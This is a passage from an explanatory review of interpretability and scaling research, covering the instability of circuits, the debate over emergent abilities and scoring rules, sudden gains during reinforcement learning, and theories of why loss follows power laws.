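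The circuit also depends on how researchers look for it. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied 15,840 combinations of published settings to GPT-2 Small on the task of identifying indirect objects. About half produced a circuit, and a typical pair of these circuits shared only 4 percent of their connections. The largest group, 41 percent of the circuits, placed the behaviour across many components, mainly in the early layers. The next largest, 28 percent, placed it in a few components, mainly in the late layers.

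Mahale found that two of these circuits of the same size led to different conclusions 27 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for random circuits, so the circuits were not arbitrary. But they also behaved differently, which means they were not just several descriptions of one mechanism. Mahale studied only one model and one task, and the instability may be smaller or larger elsewhere.

Researchers cannot settle the matter by testing every possible circuit. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections in Mahale's analysis, and a circuit can include or omit each one, so the number of possible circuits has 9,781 digits. Yavuz's test of every subset would need about a trillion runs for a group of only 40 neurons. Having many possibilities doesn't always make a good circuit hard to find, since computers can sort long lists without trying every order. But researchers must use shortcuts, such as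 using gradients to estimate the effect of changing one component at a time. Such a search can miss two components that can replace each other, because removing either one alone may have little effect.

### What an intervention establishes

A group of neurons can pass the usual causal test without containing the information it seems to contain. Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities and set 12 selected neurons to zero. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had similar effects on rephrased and new questions. Yet replacing their activity with values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because their activity was nearly the same for every question. The answer depended on a constant signal from these neurons, and there was no evidence that they carried information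 about particular capitals, such as Paris.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to sort claims by the kind of evidence they need. Its example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Type of claim | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses | A probe can read refusal from this layer |
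| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | These changes affect refusal under the conditions tested |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got past the model's safeguards, a particular change would have caused a refusal | The change would have worked for that prompt |

Most experiments that remove or patch part of a circuit support only the second type of claim. They don't show that the circuit is the only mechanism for refusal, or that it will have the same effect when someone finds a new way around the safeguards. In Yavuz's work on two-step questions, for example, the neurons chosen for one question had similar effects when Yavuz rephrased it, but much weaker effects on other questions of the same kind.

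An intervention can also give the wrong idea of what a component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of zebra finches, which stop singing when one region of the brain is briefly silenced but soon sing again if that region is permanently destroyed. The sudden silencing disrupts other regions, so its effect exaggerates the region's own role. In language models, removing an attention head can instead understate the head's role, because later layers can partly compensate for the loss, to a degree that varies with the input.

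### Better tests and firmer foundations

Better experiments can make some of these claims more reliable. Yavuz recommends comparing an intervention with a second one that uses activity from other inputs. This comparison would have exposed the constant signal in the capital questions. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a component is supposed to do and predicting which quantities will or will not change. The Dallas experiment partly met this standard, because suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, as the graph predicted.

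Joshi and colleagues accept that an explanation need not be unique, as long as researchers say which alternatives their tests cannot rule out. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. New kinds of intervention may likewise distinguish between explanations that existing interventions cannot. For example, if every change made to a set of texts affects both sentiment and topic, analysing those changes alone cannot isolate a feature for sentiment.

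A more abstract description may also be stable where individual components are not. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes even though its components changed. Likewise, the networks trained on modular addition from different seeds learned the same algorithm with different frequencies. Barez and colleagues recall work from the 1990s that described a recurrent network without using circuits, by grouping its activations into a few states and treating its behaviour as moves between them. But a common algorithm would not explain Mahale's results, because those circuits also behaved differently.

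Other proposals try to define a good explanation more exactly. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hypothesize that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract. If so, they argue, we can define precisely how faithful an explanation is to a model. They also require explanations to be causal and falsifiable.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose a research programme to find guaranteed limits on how much the details omitted from an explanation of a network could change its behaviour. They want to adapt renormalisation, which physicists use to describe a system at coarser scales. In a model of a magnet, for example, a physicist can replace each block of neighbouring atoms with one average atom, then calculate how the blocks interact.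 Physicists have a natural scale, such as distance, but nobody yet knows the right one for a neural network. The programme has not yet produced such guarantees for language models.

Even with these guarantees, a circuit found in a finished model would not explain why training produced it. The Dallas graph does not show when the step through Texas appeared, or whether the same model trained with another seed would have it. Researchers know more about induction heads because they followed models through training and varied the architecture, the data and the seed. Greenspan and colleagues include training in their programme. They conjecture that the data, the architecture and the training method together limit how fine a structure a network can learn, but they have not yet derived a particular circuit from them.

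## Sudden jumps on test tasks as language models grow

By 2022, developers had trained several families of language models whose members differed mainly in size, and some abilities seemed to exist only in the largest models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples and introduced the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that is absent from smaller models and cannot be predicted from them. Plotted against model size, the scores stay close to random guessing up to some size and then rise well above chance.

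Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters. In Google's LaMDA family, the same jump came at 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was to blame. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design, did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters, though not at 62 billion.

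These sizes are now out of date. LLaMA-13B, which was trained on more and better-filtered text, later beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Wei and colleagues had warned that an ability need not always appear at the same model size. Researchers then disagreed about whether the jumps were real, and the question was hard to settle partly because "sudden" can mean four different things.

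| What is sudden | Meaning | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| The score | A pass-or-fail rule turns steady improvement into a jump | Certain as arithmetic, and shown for many reported abilities |
| Change in training time | One model improves greatly within a short part of its training | Established in small networks and for some abilities of language models |
| Change with model size | Models below a certain size fail, and larger ones succeed | Established for some artificial tasks, but disputed for large language models |
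| The difference between seeds | Models of the same size split into successes and failures | Established in small transformers, with partial evidence from larger ones |

Sudden jumps during training and sudden jumps with model size can occur separately. For example, every model in a family might learn a skill suddenly during training, while the average final score still rises smoothly with size.

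### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose that an answer has $L$ tokens and that a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If the answer counts only when every token is right, the model's accuracy is

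$$\text{accuracy} = p^L$$

| Accuracy per token | Exact answers of ten tokens | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

As accuracy per token rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of exact answers rises from 0.001 to 0.35, with most of that gain at the end. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 100 questions, a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero, so it seems to lack the ability completely.

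Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold, because the model scores a point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory describes the general case as a hidden score $Z$ that improves with size and a test that measures only how often $Z$ exceeds some value. The jump looks sharper when the questions are closer in difficulty. Suppose $Z$ rises by one unit with each tenfold increase in model size and varies between questions along a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 0.2, accuracy climbs from 2.5 to 97.5 percent as the model grows about sixfold. If it is 1, the model must grow more than 8,000-fold for the same climb.

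Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on four sizes of GPT-3 by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. With exact scoring, the ability seemed to appear suddenly when answers had four or five digits. When they instead counted how many tokens of each answer needed correcting, the same outputs improved steadily with model size. More test questions showed that even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

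The pattern also held beyond arithmetic. Researchers had labelled many abilities as emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and over 92 percent of these cases used exact matching or multiple-choice scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues also made abilities seem to emerge in image networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

The same arithmetic applies to well-known results for three-digit addition. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, quote accuracies of 1 percent at 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. If every answer had three independent digits, the accuracy per digit would be about 22, 43 and 93 percent. Exact accuracy rises at a rate of about 21 points per tenfold increase in size between the first two models and 64 points between the last two. Accuracy per digit would rise at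 a rate of about 64 points and then 44, so its growth would slow.

Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and an answer of 2,724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also think that Schaeffer and colleagues set too high a threshold for emergence in part of their BIG-Bench analysis. There, Schaeffer and colleagues divided the range of scores by the typical change from one model to the next, and counted an ability as emergent only if the result was above 100. If four models scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the result would be only 8.5.

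The scoring argument also only partly solves the problem of prediction. To forecast when exact answers will become common on a task, researchers must first forecast the accuracy per token on that task. Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores were close to guessing. But this did not let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

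### Thresholds that smoother scores do not remove

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found cases where even a continuous score did not improve steadily, which is evidence that scoring rules do not cause every jump. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then compared scores on 12 tests with loss on the training text, for both the finished models and copies saved during training.

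On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four tests were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. Models of different sizes followed nearly the same curve, so a smaller model trained long enough to reach the same loss as a larger one did about as well.

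Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous scores. The probability of the correct option also began to rise only when the loss fell below the threshold. The Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so that lower is better, had improved earlier. That improvement did not require more correct answers, because a model can lower its score just by spreading its probability more evenly across the options. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on a randomly chosen option gets an average score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25 percent gets 0.75. The models got below 0.75 only after passing the threshold.

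This explains how a threshold in loss could look like a threshold in size. When the amount of training data is fixed, the loss of a model with $N$ parameters roughly follows

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where the other quantities are constants fitted to data. If an ability requires a loss below $\eta$, the model must have at least $N_0(\eta-L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$ parameters. More training data lowers the loss, and so lowers the size needed.

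The results contradict the idea that continuous scores always remove the threshold, but they do not show a sudden jump, because scores climbed gradually once the loss had fallen below 2.2. That figure depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens, so other developers cannot use it directly. Berti and colleagues cite a study by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same loss but very different abilities after the type of text changed.

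A 2025 study by Gu and colleagues found sharp transitions in the loss itself. The researchers mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large amount of web text. When the biographies' share of the mixture was below a critical value, models memorised almost none of them, even when each fact appeared thousands of times in training. A similar transition occurred as model size increased. Because the loss is continuous, pass-or-fail scoring cannot explain these results.

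Some tasks require a model of a minimum size, however the answers are scored. Wei and colleagues suggested that a problem with many steps, each depending on the last, may need a model with a corresponding number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives an example, an artificial retrieval task that transformers with too few layers cannot solve. This limit concerns only the number of layers, and it doesn't show that the reported jumps on MMLU or arithmetic have the same cause.

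### Success and failure at the same size

Scaling graphs usually show one trained model at each size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their seeds. They propose that each model either learns a skill or does not, and that the chance of learning it changes gradually with size.

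Their main task was addition. The models wrote each answer backwards, starting with the last digit, and received hints about which digits belonged together. They trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. The researchers used 200 seeds at every size and varied the number of layers and the number of attention heads per layer separately.

The smallest models could not add the longer numbers. Successful runs appeared abruptly once models with eight heads per layer had three layers, or once models with six layers had two heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues consider this the minimum capacity for the task. At many sizes above the minimum, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. Models had to be well above the minimum size before most runs succeeded.

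As models grew further, the most common score jumped from low to high. The average score rose more gradually, as did the share of runs with accuracy above 20 percent and the average score of those runs. In an invented example of how these results fit together, successful runs score 80 and failed runs score 0.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
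| Small | 10% | 8 | 0 |
| Medium | 40% | 32 | 0 |
| Large | 60% | 48 | 80 |
| Very large | 90% | 72 | 80 |

A researcher who trained one model of each size would have a 68 percent chance of seeing a single jump from 0 to 80, which could come at any of the three steps up in size. The researcher would also have a 28 percent chance of seeing the score fall at least once as the models grew. In a similar experiment on counting, Zhao and colleagues found that one seed gave an abrupt curve and another gave a nearly straight line.

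The counting task also had a range of widths in which wider models did worse on average. Fewer runs succeeded as the width increased, but the successful runs kept getting better. An average that falls with width can therefore hide improvement in the models that learn the skill.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact scoring had created the two groups by using a continuous score instead. They took the highest loss on any token of each answer and averaged it over all the test sums. They used the highest loss because errors are rare, and averaging over every token would hide them. The models still fell into two groups.

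### Testing the split in larger models

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. For each mixture of training data, they did this 80 times with different seeds, then continued training all the weights on news text and MMLU questions.

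When 5 percent of the data came from MMLU, most versions scored close to zero on the test. At 10 percent, one group stayed close to zero while another scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options. When MMLU made up more than 20 percent of the data, all 80 versions scored around that level or above it. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did so consistently with only 10 percent.

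The split at 10 percent remained when the researchers used the loss on the answers. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak, gave a significant result ($p < 0.001$). The loss on the training text had a single peak, so the two groups did not simply reflect general differences in how well training had gone.

The groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. A score near zero on a test with four options means a model is not giving usable answers, since random choices would score 25 percent. Learning the format can produce a real jump on a benchmark, but the improvement is in a fairly narrow skill, not in knowledge of law or history.

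The experiment also covers only part of the randomness in training, because all 80 versions took most of their weights from the same finished model and so shared nearly everything it had learned. Some versions relearned the skill and others failed, but complete training runs might differ in this way more or less often. The ten Pythia models of each size, whose attention patterns explained much of their success or failure, were complete reruns, but the largest had only 410 million parameters.

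Zhao and colleagues found another split in small models trained from scratch on artificial English sentences. The models had to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that always moves the first auxiliary instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions fitted both rules, but the test used sentences for which the two rules give different questions.

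With three layers, most models scored around 70 percent, so they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100 percent, but some scored 0 because they consistently applied the wrong rule. In the same task, the average score jumped from close to 0 to about 80 percent when the share of sentences that favoured the right rule reached 10 percent. So the chance of success can change abruptly, at least when researchers change the data in large steps.

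Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Sun and Wang compared 1,186 published models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. On all 12 benchmarks, scores changed continuously with model size, without a sharp transition, though some rose and fell in waves. Gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones, and scores declined on three of the harder ones.

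This is good evidence that size alone does not cause a sharp jump at the same point in every model. It is weaker evidence about any single family, because the models also differed in their data and training. If each family jumped at a different size, the average over thousands of models would still be smooth, just as an average over random seeds can be.

### Sudden gains during reinforcement learning

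Abrupt changes during training can be observed without comparing models of different sizes. The induction heads and Pythia models in the last section were examples from pretraining, the stage in which models learn to predict text. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) reports a similar pattern on broader benchmarks. In OLMo-2 and two other open models, accuracy rose suddenly after about 1 to 10 billion tokens, stagnated, then rose sharply again after about 300 billion.

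After pretraining, many developers now train language models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else, the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this with puzzles in which a program must sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They based the puzzles on an old computer game but invented the programming language, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, found no complete solution in 128 attempts per puzzle. Training with the all-or-nothing reward did not help.

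The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of test cases that each program passed. This improved its partial scores for about 100 steps, but the model still solved almost no puzzles completely. Next, they switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 percent of the 768 attempts in each step succeeded. The success rate then climbed suddenly to nearly 100 percent.

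The success rate on a different set of tasks, writing programs to simulate bouncing balls, rose suddenly to about 70 percent around step 200. But on a harder family of robot puzzles, the model never found a complete solution, even with rewards for partial success.

The all-or-nothing score probably makes these jumps look sharper than the underlying change. In reinforcement learning, however, the score is also what the model learns from, so a threshold in the reward can delay the learning itself. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives an averaged equation for a common training method. If $q$ is the model's chance of solving one problem, and the checker makes no mistakes, then

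$$\frac{dq}{dt} \propto \bigl[q(1-q)\bigr]^{3/2}$$

Progress is fastest at $q = 0.5$, where successes and failures are equally common, and very slow near 0 or 1. If the model starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, reaching 10 percent takes about 18 times as long as going from 10 to 90 percent. If it starts at 1 percent, the two stages take similar amounts of time. If it starts at zero, it never improves. The equation takes the starting value of $q$ as given and describes a single problem, so it does not account for skills that carry over from other problems.

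In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) derive plateaus and jumps for a model that trains on easy and hard problems together. Each problem gives a starting state and a list of moves, and the model must compute the final state. The model can already make any single move, but it needs to learn which move to attend to at each step. It gets a reward only if its final state is right.

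For long problems, the early learning signal is extremely weak, because the model rarely chooses the whole sequence correctly, and lucky guesses teach it nothing useful. Shorter problems give a stronger signal and improve the same attention pattern. How soon this helps with longer problems depends on the ratio $R$ between the length of one group of problems and the next. If $d$ is the number of possible states and $C$ is a constant set by the pretrained part of the model, the wait between mastering one length and making visible progress on the next is roughly

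$$T_{\text{large gaps}} \propto d^{\,C-1}, \qquad T_{\text{small gaps}} \lesssim d^{\,C-1-C^2/(C+R)}$$

Once the model's success rate reaches 1 percent, the time it takes to reach 99 percent grows at most in proportion to the length of the problem, apart from logarithmic factors. When the gaps between problem lengths are large, the model therefore takes much longer to reach 1 percent than to climb from there to 99 percent, so its success rate stays nearly flat and then jumps. When the gaps are small, the model starts to improve on the next length much sooner.

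Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models on multiplication. Models trained on a mixture of many similar number lengths progressed steadily from easy to hard problems. When the lengths were far apart, performance on the harder problems either stayed near zero for a long time before improving suddenly, or never improved.

The proof starts from the data, the architecture and the training rule, but it needs strong assumptions. The transformer has one layer, its feed-forward part never changes, and the moves must have a special mathematical structure. The theory explains how a model might suddenly learn to combine skills, but it assumes the model already has those skills from pretraining.

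Other work supports parts of this account. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) finds that, during a slow stage of reinforcement learning, a model called CoNet goes from failing to solving individual problems in sharp, separate jumps. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses a different theory to predict plateaus and sudden drops in regret, the gap between the reward a model gets and the best it could get. The prediction is qualitative and does not give the time of a particular drop.

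None of these theories predicts the 450-step wait in the robot puzzles. An experiment by Sun and colleagues also shows why a single measure of difficulty may not be enough. Before training the model on the main puzzles, they trained it on one of two other families of about equal difficulty. Practice in recognising colour patterns led to near-complete success on the main puzzles, which also involved finding patterns, while practice in treating the colours as digits and comparing numbers left the model stuck at a low score.

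## How smooth loss curves could hide many sudden steps

Test scores can jump as language models grow, but the loss on ordinary text falls along a smooth curve. Developers fit such curves to small models and extrapolate them to decide how large a model to train and on how much text. If models acquire some abilities in sudden steps, a theory has to explain why the loss curve is still smooth. One possibility is that there are so many steps, each lowering the loss by such a small amount, that they average out.

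### The curves and their exponents

The best-known scaling law comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 study in which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss of a model with $N$ parameters, trained on $D$ tokens, with the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}} + \frac{B}{D^{\alpha_D}}$$

Neither larger models nor more data can bring the loss below the constant $E$. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, quotes fitted exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. With these values, ten times as many parameters cut the second term by 54 percent, and ten times as much data cuts the third by 48 percent.

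The exponents are less certain than the smooth curves make them look. A later reanalysis by Besiroglu and colleagues gave 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data. A well-known fit from 2020 gave 0.076 for model size, but its formula had no constant term for the lowest reachable loss, so an exponent is hard to interpret without the formula used to fit it. Neither formula explains why the loss follows a power law.

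### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that what a network learns comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum can be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill. They assume that a network either has a given skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most useful skills first. They also assume that the share of predictions that need the $k$-th skill falls as a power law:

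$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Suppose that each prediction needs one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on those predictions from $b$ to $a$. Once a network has learned the $n$ most common skills, only predictions that need a rarer skill still have the higher loss. The average loss is then above its floor by

$$L_n - a = (b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k \;\propto\; \int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

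where the integral is a good approximation to the sum if $n$ is large. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the avoidable loss falls as one over the square root of the number of skills, so going from 100 skills to 10,000 cuts it tenfold.

| Skills learned | Share of predictions that need the latest skill | Avoidable loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 62% |
| 100 | 1 in 2,600 | 7.6% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2.6 million | 0.77% |

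Learning the 10,000th skill lowers the remaining avoidable loss by one part in 20,000, too little to notice on the overall curve. But on the predictions that need this skill, the loss drops from $b$ to $a$ in a single step.

Two more assumptions turn this into scaling laws. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a network can hold grows in proportion to $N$, and the avoidable loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If a network must see a fixed number of examples of each skill to learn it, $D$ examples are enough for about $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ skills, and the avoidable loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, cutting the avoidable loss tenfold takes 100 times as many parameters or 1,000 times as much data.

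The theory predicts the data exponent from the size exponent. Chinchilla's original size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, not far from the fitted 0.28. The reanalysis matches the theory less well, since its size exponent implies a data exponent of 0.26 but the fitted value is 0.37.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data that met its assumptions. Each input had 600 bits. A single 1 among the first 500 selected a subtask, and the network had to compute whether three particular bits among the other 100 contained an odd number of ones. Subtask frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The curves for model size were noisier than those for data,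 perhaps because the starting weights influenced which subtasks a network learned.

Other researchers have since proved that the mechanism works in a few simplified settings. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) does so for the same set of subtasks, using the equations for two-layer linear networks. None of these proofs shows that ordinary text is made up of such skills.

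### Looking for the skills in a language model

To look for signs of separate skills in real models, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens in seven Pythia models. Across the six smallest, the average loss followed a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model did not fit the curve. On some tokens, the loss dropped sharply between one model size and the next. On most, it fell over several increases in size, so if skills are discrete, predicting a typical token must use more than one. They had only one model of each size and acknowledge that some of the sharp drops could be noise from the random seed.

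They then tried to identify the skills. If a model uses the same internal parts to predict two tokens, the gradients of the loss on those tokens should point in similar directions. They calculated gradients for 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped the tokens with similar gradients. One group consisted of numbers that continue a sequence, such as the next number in a numbered list. Many other groups contained repeated occurrences of one token that was predictable for the same reason each time, and some had no clear meaning.

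If the groups correspond to skills, their sizes should also follow a power law. Given the exponent of 0.083, a plot of size against rank on logarithmic scales should have a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which fits the prediction and fits equally well the slope of −1.34 that Chinchilla's exponent implies. The test hardly constrains the theory, because the values of $\alpha$ at the two ends of this uncertainty range imply very different gains from a tenfold larger model, either 9 percent or 64 percent less avoidable loss.

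Michaud and colleagues also chose the number of groups, as one chooses the dictionary size for a sparse autoencoder, and their method treats every token as depending on a single skill. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They accept that a smooth process might explain gradual improvement more simply than many overlapping steps.

If the theory is right, researchers could forecast when a model will gain a skill by estimating how often the skill would help it predict its training text. Frequency alone is unlikely to be enough, because in the experiments on attention patterns described earlier, the time a model took to learn a task also depended heavily on how hard the right pattern was to find.

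### Other routes to the same curve

A power law can also arise without any discrete skills. Sharma and Kaplan derived one from the geometry of the data. Suppose the inputs lie on a surface with $d$ dimensions, and a network approximates a smooth function by dividing the surface into $N$ cells. Each cell has a width of about $N^{-1/d}$. If the network fits a straight-line approximation in each cell, its error is proportional to the square of the width, and the squared error falls as $N^{-4/d}$. An exponent of 0.34 would require about 12 dimensions, and one of 0.083 about 48. In this account, a larger network approximates the same function more accurately, without any sudden steps.

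Superposition offers another explanation. Two random directions in a space with $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so if most of the loss comes from interference between features, doubling a layer's width should roughly halve the loss. Yizhou Liu and others showed in 2025 that superposition can produce a power law even when the frequencies of the features do not follow one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power laws in models trained on random walks on graphs, whose data had no explicit power-law structure. The power law that Michaud and colleagues assume for skills is therefore sufficient but not necessary to produce a scaling law.

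The most precise prediction so far comes from the statistics of text. It builds on studies of artificial languages whose sentences have phrases nested inside phrases, where networks could use longer contexts when they had more data. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) turns this finding into a formula for real text.

Their argument starts from how far back a model can look. The correlation between two tokens $n$ positions apart fades roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. In a sample of $D$ tokens, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about $1/\sqrt D$. The model can therefore use context only up to a distance

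$$n^* \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$$

Longer contexts make the next token easier to predict. The uncertainty that remains after seeing $n$ tokens falls towards its minimum as $n^{-\gamma}$. Putting $n^*$ into this expression gives the scaling law:

$$L(D) - L_\infty \propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

Cagnetta and colleagues measured $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for two collections of text and compared the result with the loss of small transformers trained on different amounts of that text.

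| Text | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted exponent | Effect of ten times as much data on the avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by GPT models) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 35% lower |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 28% lower |

The measured exponents agreed with these predictions within their uncertainty over most of the range tested. The loss curves for different context lengths also coincided after rescaling, as the theory predicts.

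The formula predicts the curve's exponent without being fitted to that curve. The prediction still relies on trained models as well as text, because nobody can count enough long sequences to measure $\gamma$ directly. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the models' losses, and different architectures gave consistent values. For WikiText, they took $\beta$ from distances of up to about 32 tokens, beyond which the correlations fade at a different rate.

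The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to make good use of all the context within its reach. It also applies only when performance is limited by data rather than by model size or computing power. In the experiments, the usable context was a few dozen tokens, while current models take in more than 100,000 tokens and train on trillions. Cagnetta and colleagues do not know whether the theory holds at that scale.

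| Explanation | What greater scale provides | What sets the exponent | Hidden steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | More skills | How quickly skills become rarer | Yes |
| Geometry of the data | A finer approximation | The number of dimensions of the data | No |
| Superposition | Less interference | How much directions overlap | No |
| Statistics of text | Longer usable context | How quickly correlations and uncertainty fade | A threshold for each distance |

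The last explanation also contains thresholds, since a model can use context from a given distance back only once it has enough data. In TinyStories, using context ten times further back takes about 58 times as much data. But the theory does not predict which skills a model will gain from the extra context. A smooth loss curve is therefore no evidence for or against hidden steps.

### Abilities that appear when pieces join up

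Percolation theory studies how random links join separate points into clusters. With few links, all the clusters are small. Once the density of links passes a critical value, one cluster suddenly grows to include a large share of the points. Researchers have used this theory to explain two aspects of how neural networks learn.

Brill uses percolation theory to explain why the frequencies of skills might follow a power law. Each possible input is a point on a grid, and two neighbouring points are linked if the same rule works for both. Each cluster of linked points corresponds to one skill. If the links are random and their density is exactly critical, cluster sizes follow a power law. For data with at least six dimensions, the theory gives $\alpha = 1$. Well above the critical density, one giant cluster dominates, and the theory becomes the geometric explanation.

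With $\alpha = 1$, the exponent for data should be 0.5, but the measured values are 0.28 and 0.37. Brill's calculation assumes an ideal learner, so Brill interprets the difference as a sign that language models could use data more efficiently. This makes the theory hard to refute, because a low exponent could mean either an inefficient model or a wrong theory. Brill's experiments used a simple nearest-neighbour method on simulated clusters, not neural networks. Also, nothing in the theory requires real data to be near the critical density. Brill suggests that people choose data near this density because data with far fewer links would allow only memorising, and data with far more would be very inefficient to learn.

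Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) apply percolation to the timing of sudden abilities in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. An entity could have properties only from its own class, much as a man can walk and a telephone can ring. The model had to write valid sentences and put scrambled ones in order.

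The model learned the grammar in about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which verbs could go with which subjects and objects, and soon afterwards it got better at unscrambling sentences that required this knowledge. Later, it began to correctly combine entities with descriptive properties it had never seen them with.

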